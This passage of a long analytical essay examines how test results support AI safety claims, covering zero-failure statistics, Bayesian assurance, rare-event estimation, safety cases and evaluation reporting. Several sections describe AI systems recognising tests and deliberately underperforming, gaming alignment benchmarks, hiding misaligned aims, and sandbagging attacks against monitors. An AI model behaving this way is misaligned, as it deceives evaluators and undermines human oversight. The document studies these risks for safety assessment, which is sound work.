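Carmakers can't speed up road tests this way. In the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) started from the 2013 American rate of 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show at 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. That would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. If the fleet's death rate equaled the human one, measuring it to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles. The same hundred cars would need about 400 years to drive that far, and about 96 deaths would be expected over that distance.

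Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles would be enough to test for them. The RAND result is therefore a reason not to rely on test drives to rule out rare harms before release. A large commercial fleet could eventually cover the distance, but its passengers would be taking part in the test. Strigini defended the reasoning in a mailing-list message that Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. He noted that it assumes that the car and its use don't change and that accident-free driving is the only evidence available.

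Drug regulators openly accept a similar limit. ICH's *Population Exposure* (1995) is a guideline agreed by regulators and drug companies in Europe, Japan and the United States for medicines used long-term to treat non-life-threatening conditions. Under it, about 1,500 people should have taken the drug before approval, with 300 to 600 treated for six months and 100 for a year. If none of those 100 has a serious reaction, the true rate over a year is probably no more than 3%, according to the guideline, which is again 3/n.

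If none of the 1,500 patients experiences a particular harm, its true rate could still be 1 in 500. A reaction that affects one patient in 5,000 would have about a three-in-four chance of not appearing in the trials, and would then injure about 200 of the first million users. ICH doesn't expect trials to characterise events rarer than about 1 in 1,000. It asks for more patients when animal studies or related drugs raise concerns, or when the drug's benefit is small. An AI developer could follow that practice with little effort by stating the smallest failure rate that its test could have detected.

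### What earlier knowledge adds

The calculations so far use only the test results. Engineers usually also know something about how a system works and how similar ones performed, and Bayesian statistics lets them include that knowledge. They start by assigning a probability to every possible failure rate, then revise those probabilities as results arrive. But when no test has failed, the answer depends heavily on the starting probabilities, and hardly anyone can justify a complete set of them.

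Bishop, Littlewood, Strigini, Zhao and others developed conservative Bayesian inference to get round this. An assessor makes only a limited statement, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is below this target". The method then uses whichever set of starting probabilities fits that statement and leads to the least favourable conclusion.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies conservative Bayesian inference to the RAND problem. Suppose a company is 90% confident, before any road test, that its car is 100 times safer than a human driver. The least favourable assumption is that the other 10% falls on a car barely worse than a human driver, because a road test is least likely to detect a bad car of that kind. The odds on the good car start at 9 to 1. Confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so testing only has to roughly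 double them.

A clean run of 69 million miles is enough, a quarter of the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation. The good car would complete it about 99% of the time and the bad one about 47% of the time, a ratio of a little over two. But if the company starts only 10% confident, testing has to multiply the odds by 171, and the required distance rises to 476 million miles.

The first test is quite weak because the bad car had nearly an even chance of passing it. Most of the final 95% confidence was there before the test. The same proportions hold for the AI example. A developer who starts out 90% confident that its model's failure rate is 100 times below 0.3% needs about 250 prompts without a failure to support the 0.3% claim, while one who starts out 10% confident needs about 1,700.

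A regulator would therefore have to examine the initial confidence at least as closely as the test. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on how many similar systems, after similar checks, turned out to be free of dangerous faults. They also suggest using simple safety mechanisms that engineers can verify by ordinary methods, such as a device that brings a car to a safe stop. An AI developer might be able to justify initial confidence in an access control in these ways, but would have much more trouble with the language model itself, which has no comparable record. Driving without failures, however long it continues, also can't support a claim stronger than the target in the assessor's original statement. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), which reviews ways to cut road testing, concludes that Bayesian statistics alone doesn't justify fewer miles.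 That seems right, since the reduction comes from the earlier evidence.

Even a conservative assessment method needs detailed records. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied the classifiers that decide whether a self-driving car needs to intervene. Such a classifier can raise a needless alarm or miss a danger. If the log records that the classifier failed but not which error it made, an assessor who tries to use the log conservatively can still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion. An AI developer that counts needless refusals and dangerous answers together as "errors" would run a similar risk.

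### Related prompts

The formula treats each test as separate evidence, but testers often write one dangerous request and then vary it. If the model refuses the first version, it will probably refuse the rest.

Suppose 1,000 prompts consist of 50 families of 20, and results within a family have a correlation of 0.5. Correlation runs from 0, where one result doesn't help predict another, to 1, where all results in a family are the same. A standard correction from survey statistics divides the number of prompts by 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.5, or 10.5, so the 1,000 prompts count as about 95. The ceiling on the failure rate then rises from 0.3% to about 3%. With a correlation of 1, the prompts would count as only 50.

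A tester can't estimate the correlation between test results from a run of passes, because every result is the same. The tester has to estimate it from earlier models that failed, or assume a high value.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applies this kind of correction to ordinary tests of language models. Miller, who works at Anthropic, treats a test's questions as a sample from a much larger set that the tester could have asked. The standard error measures how much the score would vary between such samples, and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the score. For groups of related questions, he uses clustered standard errors, which include the correlations between questions in the same group.

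On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error for an Anthropic model was 3.05 times the simple one. Because precision grows with the square root of the sample size, those questions gave about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, a test of 250 mathematics questions, each in several languages, and only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test, so a tester can't apply the same correction to every test.

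Asking each question several times averages out luck in the model's answers but adds no new questions. In an example of Miller's where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, repetition can remove at most two thirds of the variance in the average score.

Miller's method also applies to claims that a new model is about as capable as an old one. Anthropic used such a claim to argue that Opus 5.5 had not reached CB-2. Miller recommends comparing two models question by question, since models tend to do well or badly on the same questions. In his invented example, two models score 83.6% and 86.7% on 164 programming questions. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 7.2 points in favour of the second to 1 point in favour of the first. A tester could truthfully report no significant difference, even though the data would also fit a seven-point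 lead for the second model.

These methods are old, and software for them is easy to find. *evalci* (2026), a program that calculates such errors for language model tests, does not claim to introduce new statistical methods. Simple error bars fail when a model passes every test, which is when safety testers most need them. The usual formula then gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that no uncertainty remains. The right figure to report is the 3/n ceiling, corrected for related prompts.

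Reports don't always give readers enough information to work out what a run of passed tests shows. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) audited one early zero or near-zero result from each of several developers. OpenAI's came from repeated attempts at a single task. Anthropic's was a count of challenges, with 30 attempts at each. In Google's Gemini report, the model had between 5 and 30 attempts, depending on the challenge. The audit covered too few results to establish how common such reporting is, but it shows that "0%" can refer to different things.

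Suppose a model fails all 30 attempts at each of ten hacking challenges. The question is usually whether it could solve other challenges of that kind, so the sample size is ten and the upper limit on its success rate is 26%. Counting the 300 attempts as the sample would make that limit seem to be 1%.

In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) used conservative Bayesian inference to account for doubt about whether test results are independent. They found that assuming independence is sometimes harmless, but in other cases a run with no failures justified less confidence than a run with some. This is because a system whose failures come in long bursts can pass every test until the first burst starts, while a few isolated failures are evidence that the system doesn't fail in long bursts.

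### Attackers and updates

A fixed failure rate makes sense when inputs come at random from a stable source, as gusts of wind do for an aircraft, but an attacker chooses the inputs. If a random jailbreak prompt worked 0.3% of the time, someone who tried 1,000 unrelated prompts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. Someone who learned from each refusal would probably need fewer attempts. If that person then posted a successful prompt online, the failure rate would depend mostly on how many people copied it.

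Testers can partly avoid this problem by counting attackers instead of prompts. If 20 experts each spend a week on the safeguards and all of them fail, then by the formula, up to 14% of similar experts could still succeed in a week. This bound is more useful than a rate per prompt, but it applies only to people with similar skill and time who work separately. A small panel also can't rule out much when thousands of people may try.

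Another problem is that developers retrain models and change their instructions and filters, sometimes within days of a test. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) holds that testing supports a reliability claim only for the software version tested. Followed strictly, that rule would soon make most published AI results obsolete, so developers argue that the new version is no worse than the old one.

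Zhao and colleagues calculated how much testing a new version would still need under such an argument. Suppose the old version of their car has driven the 69 million clean miles. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% sure, it needs about 19 million miles of its own. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, far more than the original car, because 80% confidence that it is no worse than the old version is a weaker starting point than the 90% confidence the company had in its first design.

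A change in how people use a system has a similar effect. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, considered an unchanged self-driving car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. Its assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. In this example, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure counted for only as much as about 120 summer ones, and additional winter scenarios added less and less. The figures depend on the assumptions and don't transfer to language models, but they are a reason to doubt that all of a model's test results can carry over to its successor.

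### Estimating failures too rare to see

A pass or fail result does not show how likely the model was to fail. Two prompts may both produce a refusal in a test, even though one would produce a dangerous answer once in a thousand tries and the other once in a billion. Researchers have begun to use such differences to estimate the rates of failures that ordinary testing would miss.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led from Anthropic, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure how likely each prompt is to produce the bad behaviour. They can do this by sampling many answers or, with less computation, by calculating the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer. They then plot how the risk rises among the ten riskiest prompts in the test and extend the trend to a much larger number of prompts.

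Suppose the worst prompt in a typical 100 produces a harmful answer once in a million (10⁶) tries, and the worst in 1,000 does so once in 10,000 (10⁴). The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that each further tenfold increase in prompts reduces the exponent to two-thirds of its previous value. The worst prompt in 10,000 should then produce a harmful answer about once in 460 tries, and the worst in 100,000 about once in 60. A test of 1,000 prompts, with one answer to each, would almost certainly have found no harmful answers.

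Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts by generating 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, their forecasts for the single riskiest prompt were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

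A factor of ten is a wide margin of error, but a clean run of 900 tests gives no forecast, only an upper limit on the failure rate. The forecasting method looks useful for deciding where to test harder, and less suitable as the sole basis for a release. It relies on ten prompts, so one unusual prompt can shift the forecast. Jones and colleagues could check it only up to the largest scale they had the resources to test, whereas deployed models handle billions of queries a day. They also assumed that test prompts and real ones come from the same source, and that attackers don't adapt.

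Other researchers make the rare event happen more often and then correct for the increase. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) credits Wu and Hilton with first setting out the problem for language models and describes one such method. Researchers alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more readily. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a given answer, each occurrence of that answer counts as one thousandth of an occurrence. This method, called importance sampling, needs far fewer samples than waiting for the original model to fail.

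The paper's own method divides the rare event into stages. If one sample in ten reaches the first stage, one in ten of those reaches the second, and so on through six stages, the event has a probability of one in a million. A researcher can estimate each one-in-ten step from a modest number of samples. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, do something similar with half-written answers. They use signals from inside the model to identify the ones that seem most likely to end badly, and sample more continuations of those. They then weight the results so that the final estimate still applies to the original model. They report more efficient and more reliable estimates than direct sampling on safety tasks, with both small and large models.

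All of these techniques could replace "no failures in 1,000 tests" with an estimate of how close the model came to failing. They need access to many samples, and often to the model's internal workings, which outside testers may not have. A low estimate also applies only to the kinds of prompt used to produce it and to the model's behaviour under test. If the model recognises that it is being tested, it may behave differently in use.

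## How test results are joined to a safety claim, and where the link fails

Even a carefully estimated failure rate describes only the test. A developer needs an argument to connect it to a claim about a released model. Several older industries require engineers to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now both refer to safety cases in their safety frameworks.

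A safety case starts with a top claim. Its writers divide this into sub-claims that would together make it true, and keep dividing until evidence can settle each one. The case also needs an argument, which *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines as the rule that connects the evidence to the claim.

Writers easily forget to include the argument that links their evidence to a safety claim. Feakins and colleagues cite a published template for AI and hacking in which the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack is followed directly by evidence, with no explanation of why that evidence is enough.

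A defeater is a reason why a piece of evidence or a step of the argument may fail to support its claim. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) say the writers of a safety case should record every defeater they can think of. Before the case is finished, the writers must refute each one or openly accept it as a remaining risk.

### A small safety case

Suppose a developer wants to claim that its new model cannot meaningfully help a novice make a known biological weapon. The developer first has to define "novice" and "meaningfully". A novice might be someone with a basic technical background, and "meaningfully" might mean by more than a stated margin over what the same person could do with an internet search. The argument could then have five steps.

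| Step | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The tests cover the tasks that stop novices, and can tell a model that would help from one that wouldn't | Expert study of where novices fail; scores of weaker and stronger models | Models have saturated the tests, meaning that nearly all of them score close to the top |
| 2. The model scored below a limit set in advance, and the score reflects its ability | Test results | The model saw the questions or answers in training, or could look them up |
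| 3. The testers brought out the most the model can do | Records of the methods, tools and time used; tests of a version without safeguards | The elicitation was weak, or the model recognised the test and held back |
| 4. The help that the model can still give is too small to matter | A trial of novices with and without the model | Expert opinion has replaced the measurement |
| 5. The released system can do no more than the tested one | Records of versions, settings and tools | The two configurations differ |

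The top claim depends on all five steps. A low score in step 2 means little if the testers gave up early or if the developer then releases a different system from the one tested.

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish a measured claim, such as "the model scored below the limit", from a useful one, such as "the model cannot help a novice". Getting from the first to the second requires a theory of why the measurement matters. Aircraft engineers have such theories for their software tests. Bloomfield and Rushby think that such theories are mostly missing for AI and that random testing and red-teaming therefore justify only very low confidence.

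Leading developers can rarely make this claim any more. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the lower of its two thresholds for such weapons, so it released the model with stronger safeguards. Anthropic was then making a safeguard claim, which needs a different case. An Anthropic risk report divides that case among real-time filters, later monitoring of conversations, access controls, rewards for reporting flaws, threat intelligence, rapid response, and security for the model's weights. Each of these needs its own evidence. The five steps above still apply to any rule-out claim, including the claim that Opus 5.5 can't help with new weapons.

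### What can defeat each step

A saturated test, such as one on which every model scores 95%, cannot show that a model lacks an ability. By February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the company's tests of autonomous research, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. The developer can then write harder tests, which takes time, or rely on other evidence. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic relied mainly on a staff survey.

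Once a model scores high on an easy test for a dangerous capability, the test can no longer support a claim that the model lacks that capability. A developer that keeps reporting the test should say so. The high score doesn't prove that the model is dangerous.

Test contamination usually makes a model look more able than it is. Overestimating ability is the safer error when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, unless the developer argues that a new model is no better than an old one whose score was also inflated. Contamination is worse for claims about good behaviour, because a model trained on an honesty test may have learned only to pass it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game their alignment benchmarks.

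Keeping test questions out of the training data is not enough when the model can search the web during the test. Anthropic corrected Opus 4.6's scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, after flagging solutions that the test's designers had not intended.

**Weak elicitation.** The most direct evidence on novices comes from trials in which people attempt part of the work with and without a model. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven developers, lists such a trial only for Anthropic. Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

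Removing the safeguards was good elicitation, and the control group allowed a real comparison. But two days is a short time to learn to use the model, and a written plan is only part of the work. The groups were also small. If 20% of novices would complete a task alone and 40% would with a model's help, a pass-or-fail trial with ten people in each group would still have about a 22% chance of finding no benefit at all.

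Models can often tell when someone is testing them, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Testers can count how often a model mentions this suspicion in its reasoning. Opus 4.6 improved on its predecessor by this measure, according to Anthropic's system card, as quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. However, Anthropic adds that other analysis confounds the result, because the model can often distinguish tests from real use without saying so. A lower count may therefore mean only that the model mentions its suspicion less often.

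Anthropic's researchers also looked for the effect inside the model. They found patterns of internal activity associated with recognising a test, then suppressed them. According to the result thezvi quotes, this modestly increased some misaligned behaviour, particularly going along with misuse and with harmful instructions from whoever sets the model up. Results on other tests changed little. This is quite good evidence that the problem exists and that it was still limited in that model. But the evidence depends on the researchers having found the right patterns, since a model might recognise tests in ways they did not suppress.

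The Opus 4.6 result is about willingness to misbehave, so it bears more on claims about safeguards and reliability than on claims about ability. In the novice case, a model might recognise a test of dangerous knowledge and deliberately do badly. A tester can look for this by training the model briefly on similar tasks and seeing whether its score jumps. A large jump would suggest that the model already had the ability.

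Evaluation awareness also makes results that look excellent harder to interpret. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, in which a training method cut covert misbehaviour from over 10% to under 1%. The OpenAI and Apollo researchers could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the models realising they were being tested.

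A safety test may use a different configuration from the released product. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent, working through tasks with tools, without the additional safeguards the company applies in production. In those tests, the model refused malicious security requests less often than any other model in the comparison. A customer can't tell from this how often the released product refuses, because the product has extra filters. Testing without the filters is cautious, but the developer then needs separate evidence about them.

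The filters change too. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with what it calls a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks on its cyber safeguards, while it works to reduce false alarms. Once it narrows that margin, the results for the September version will no longer describe the product. Lee and colleagues add that many applications use another company's model, which that company may update without asking the application's owner. The owner can't freeze the tested configuration as an aircraft maker can.

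### Expert judgement in place of measurement

The Opus 4.6 survey is the clearest case of opinion replacing a test. Anthropic asked 16 of its staff about the model's ability to do the job of an entry-level researcher, a grade it calls L4, including whether the model could become a drop-in L4 "in the next 3 months with modest scaffolding or tooling improvements". Scaffolding is the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 could not easily automate such jobs, and inferred from this that the risk of it automating any kind of research was very low.

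METR (2026) reviewed the argument and did not think that Anthropic's risk report adequately supported its conclusion. It criticised the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and judged that the answers provided little evidence about the level of risk. By the same arithmetic that applies to a run of passed tests, even if all 16 people had answered "no", 17% of similar colleagues could still disagree.

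The main problem is that people are poor judges of how much AI helps them, and a larger survey would not have fixed that. METR cites a trial it published in 2025, in which experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster when the tools had actually made them 19% slower. Those tools are now old, but the trial is still a reason to be wary of relying on impressions. Anthropic's staff were also judging their employer's product, though they knew the work far better than any outsider.

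The question was also too narrow. METR objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI would speed up research substantially before it could do all of it. Suppose AI does half of a laboratory's work almost instantly. The other half still needs people, so nobody has a drop-in replacement, but the laboratory now works twice as fast. All 16 respondents could therefore have been correct to answer "no" even if the danger they were supposed to assess was already present.

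Anthropic's current criterion, which it applied to Opus 5.5, avoids that mistake because it is based on a sustained doubling in the pace of development, which can at least be measured. But attributing the doubling to AI requires an estimate of how fast the company would have moved without AI, and no one can confirm that a doubling is sustained until it has lasted for some time. A laboratory whose pace had doubled only last month could therefore truthfully report that it had seen no sustained doubling.

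METR later examined this kind of evidence with much more access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Its companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain how to combine it. Replacing a survey with a measured quantity therefore gave the two organisations something more specific to disagree about, but they still had to rely on judgement.

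### How doubts add up

Suppose the developer in the novice example is 95% confident in each of its five steps. If the doubts are independent, its confidence that all five hold is 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

The doubts about the five steps may not be independent. In the best case, the steps all hold or all fail together, and overall confidence stays at 95%. In the worst case, no two steps ever fail together, so the five doubts of 5% add up to 25% and overall confidence falls to 75%. A developer who cannot show how the doubts are related can guarantee only 75%. To guarantee 95% overall, the developer would need 99% confidence in each step. With 20 steps at 95%, the guaranteed figure falls to zero.

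This is confidence in the argument, and the model may be harmless even if the argument fails. But if a mistake could kill many people, a 25% chance that the argument is unsound may matter much more than the small failure rate found in testing.

A second argument for the same claim can strengthen the case for it. If two arguments each have a 10% chance of being wrong and fail independently, the chance that both are wrong is 1%. But a model that recognises tests could undermine every argument based on its behaviour in them, in which case a second argument of that kind adds little.

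Engineers disagree about whether to put numbers on such doubts. In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA published a review of 12 proposed methods for calculating confidence in a safety argument. The proposers had usually given an example in which their method produced a plausible answer, but had rarely tested it by experiment or against past projects. Graydon and Holloway showed that the methods could also produce implausible answers, and concluded that the methods needed more validation before anyone used them to help approve a critical system.

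Bloomfield and Rushby use numbers more cautiously in a method they call Assurance 2.0. Assessors first check that each step follows from the ones below it without a gap, and that they can't think of any new information that would change their minds. They estimate confidence only if the argument passes both checks, and they combine the estimates conservatively, for instance by adding up the doubts as in the 75% calculation. Checking the logic first prevents high confidence in four steps from hiding a missing fifth.

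The arithmetic doesn't show where the 95% for each step came from, which was a large part of Graydon and Holloway's objection, so it is more useful for criticising a safety case than for defending one. Even without precise figures, it is clear that five fairly convincing steps make a less convincing whole. The logical standard is also very demanding for AI. Almost anyone can think of information that would overturn the novice case, such as a discovery that the model had held back during testing, so by Bloomfield and Rushby's standard the case would remain unfinished until the developer dealt with that possibility.

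### The charge of confirmation bias

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, published in 2009, found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, and had treated their work as paperwork to confirm this. The manufacturer handed over its part with about 40% of the hazards still open and about 30% unclassified.

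Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made a broader version of this criticism in 2011. She argued that people asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and give less weight to anything that suggests otherwise. She thought engineers should instead try to show how the system could cause harm. She also complained that supporters of safety cases had little evidence that safety cases worked better than other methods.

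AI developers face the same temptation, with added commercial pressure. A team that must finish a safety case before a launch date has a reason to stop testing when the results look good. It can also point to a successful earlier model, much as the Nimrod's engineers could point to 30 years of flying.

Bloomfield and Rushby agree. They call complacency and confirmation bias the primary hazards in making an assurance case, and Assurance 2.0 is largely an attempt to counter them. Besides listing defeaters, the writers of the case can start from the claim that the system is unsafe and try to refute it. Someone else can also write a counter-case arguing that the system is unsafe.

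They also ask how much a piece of evidence should change an assessor's confidence, and whether it fits the opposite claim equally well. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. A model without the ability would fail the test for it 99% of the time. A model with the ability would usually recognise the test and fail on purpose, so it would fail 90% of the time. If the model fails, the assessor's confidence that it lacks the ability should rise only from 50% to about 52%. A developer could truthfully present that failure as supporting evidence, even though it adds almost no support.

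These techniques help only if the people using them want to find problems, or if someone with authority makes them look. A developer can list ten weak defeaters and refute them all. The Nimrod disaster is a good reason to distrust a safety case written by people who had already made up their minds. It is a weaker reason to do without a written argument. System cards already make safety claims without stating the steps from test results to claim, so they are open to the same bias and are harder to check.

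### What AI safety cases have left out

Haddon-Cave found that the Nimrod team had not properly done the work underlying its safety case. Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers have mostly adopted the safety case document without that work. In other industries, engineers start a safety case during design and revise it until they retire the system. They list the hazards, change the design to remove or reduce them, and record who accepted the remaining risk. AI researchers have concentrated on the decision to deploy a finished model. According to Feakins and colleagues, the usual argument is that the developer tested the model and found no serious problem.

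Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft, which are safe to fly because of decisions made throughout their development, not because they didn't crash when tested. They warn of "paper safety", where the safety case only justifies what the company had already decided to do.

The analogy is slightly unfair to AI developers, who do try to make models safer during training and cannot design a model's behaviour part by part. Lee and colleagues stress that developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, so an AI safety case has to rely more on testing than an aircraft's does. But the omitted part of the process is the one that matters most in aviation. Bloomfield and Rushby write that no modern aircraft has crashed because its software failed to meet its specification. They attribute the accidents to earlier mistakes about what the system needed to do to be safe.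 The designers of the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, had not dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor.

Feakins and colleagues sketch a fuller safety case whose top claim is that an AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. It addresses two hazards: a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction, and a model that only pretends to share its developer's aims. For each hazard, the argument covers development, deployment and the period after release. For weapons, the developer would start with the training data, which contain relevant knowledge, then consider how far later training and filters can reduce the risk, and record the remaining risk and who accepted it.

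In the novice case, this would add evidence about why the model lacks the ability. A developer might, for instance, have removed the relevant material from the training data, which would support the test results in a way that more tests could not. Bloomfield and Rushby give a nuclear example: knowing that a power reactor's core doesn't hold enough fissile material for a nuclear explosion is more reassuring than calculating that an explosion is very unlikely. Filtering training data is much less conclusive, since a model may work out what was removed or look it up.

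The sketch organises the evidence well, but Feakins and colleagues take most of that evidence from existing AI research and don't show that it is sufficient. When a diagram includes a training method with a success rate of over 99%, someone still has to decide whether the remaining failures are acceptable.

Researchers also disagree about whether developers are ready to write safety cases. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outside testers embedded in AI companies should try to verify or falsify the developer's safety claims. Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, thinks companies' current claims about loss of control are too vague to be tested this way. She wants investigators to produce much more evidence first, by testing their own hypotheses as scientists do, and to publish as much of it as possible.

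These proposals suit different claims. An outsider could check most steps of the novice case today, because each is a specific claim that could turn out to be false. Nobody could check "the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low" without first breaking it into smaller claims, and the research needed to do that well doesn't yet exist.

METR advises starting an assessment of loss-of-control risk with three questions. Investigators should examine incidents inside the company and ask whether training may have hidden signs of worse misalignment. They should also determine whether AI agents used inside the company could do serious harm undetected, and estimate how much automation is speeding up the growth of AI abilities.

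Testing whether monitoring catches harmful agents has a practical advantage: the result doesn't depend on the model being aligned. Testers can instruct a model to cause harm secretly and see whether the monitoring detects it. If the monitoring detects it reliably, the developer has some protection even if its alignment tests were misleading. The result still depends on eliciting the model's best attacks, because a model that deliberately attacks badly would make the monitoring look better than it is.

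### Whether safety cases reduce accidents

There is little evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. Britain began requiring them for offshore oil and gas installations in 1992, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Offshore safety then improved, and many people in the industry partly credited the new requirement. But Britain also changed the regulator, and operators improved their equipment and management, so we can't tell from the improvement how much safety cases contributed.

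Wide use of safety cases is not evidence that they work. Feakins and colleagues cite a 2014 estimate that three quarters of British military aircraft had safety cases in one standard diagram notation, but this shows only that the method was common. The Nimrod had a safety case too, and one of the aircraft caught fire and crashed in 2006. American airliners have an excellent safety record under rules that specify what manufacturers must demonstrate but don't require them to set out the whole argument in one explicit safety case.

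No one has randomly assigned similar projects to write a safety case or not and then counted the accidents in each group. Such an experiment would be very hard to run because serious accidents are rare and no two projects are alike. For AI, researchers could more feasibly plant known faults in the evidence, give two groups of reviewers the same test results but only one group a safety case, and compare how many faults each group finds. That would test whether a safety case helps people notice bad arguments, which is most of what its supporters promise.

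## What AI evaluation reports leave out

Reviewers can catch a bad argument only if the report contains the facts that expose it. The makers of Heron, the invented chatbot, left out a whole test, but smaller omissions can also mislead. Each line of this table would change how much weight a reader should give the claim that Heron refused all 200 requests for help with poisoning.

| What the reader cannot see | How it could happen with Heron |
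|---|---|
| The test itself | The 200 requests are one question in 200 wordings |
| The system tested | A filter blocked 150 of the requests, and most customers will not have it |
| The comparison | Every other chatbot on the market also refused all 200 |
| The rule of interpretation | The company never decided how many failures would have stopped the release |
| Other tests | In long conversations, Heron gave the help in 31 of 50 attempts |
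| Dissent | Two of the five testers opposed the release |
| The true weight of a result | The 31 failures are on page 212, and the summary calls Heron robust |

Anyone who wants to measure omissions in real reports first needs a list of what a good report would contain.

### The STREAM standard

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, August 2025) provides such a list for one kind of test, in which a model answers questions relevant to chemical or biological weapons. The standard has 28 criteria in six categories and draws on advice from 23 experts in government, universities, non-profit groups and AI companies.

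| Category | Criteria | What the developer should report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which danger the test bears on, which scores would count for or against it, and a sample question |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number and format of the questions, who or what graded the answers, and how far graders agreed |
| Model elicitation | 3 | The exact version, the safeguards in force, and the methods used to get the best performance |
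| Model performance | 3 | Average or best scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How human experts did on the same test, or why there is no such comparison and what replaces it |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would have overturned it, a forecast, the time available to study the results, and any disagreements |

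One criterion concerns results that show with high confidence that a model has a dangerous ability ("rule in") or lacks it ("rule out"). In a hypothetical example, novices score 60% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. The test is much easier than helping someone at a real bench, so a model that scores below 60% very probably lacks expert skill. A higher score is only weak evidence of danger, so more testing is needed. The developer should also state whether it chose the 60% threshold before or after seeing the model's score.

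Under a related criterion, the developer should describe the results that would have changed the report's overall conclusion, and state whether it had registered those conditions in advance, publicly or with a credible third party.

McCaslin and colleagues want the developer to summarise any serious dispute over the results and explain how it was handled. If nobody disagreed, the developer should say so, because otherwise readers can't tell whether there was no dispute or the report left it out. In their sample answer, three of eight safety staff object to the risk rating. An outside panel backs the rating by two to one, and the developer keeps it but agrees to retest the model sooner.

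STREAM measures only the quality of reporting. A developer could run a worthless test, describe it fully and get full marks, so McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the marks to judge whether a model is safe. Only what is in the report itself counts, so a developer gets no credit for linking to a paper that contains the human scores. This is strict but fair to readers with little time. A larger limitation is that this version doesn't fully cover red-teaming or trials with novices. Anthropic's claim that its models fall short of CB-2 depends mostly on red-teaming, so much of that claim would remain unexamined even if its report got full marks under STREAM.

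### How real reports score

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies the standard to the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the researchers graded the reporting separately, then all three met to settle disagreements, occasionally by majority vote. They sent their assessments to the companies for comment before publishing in October 2025.

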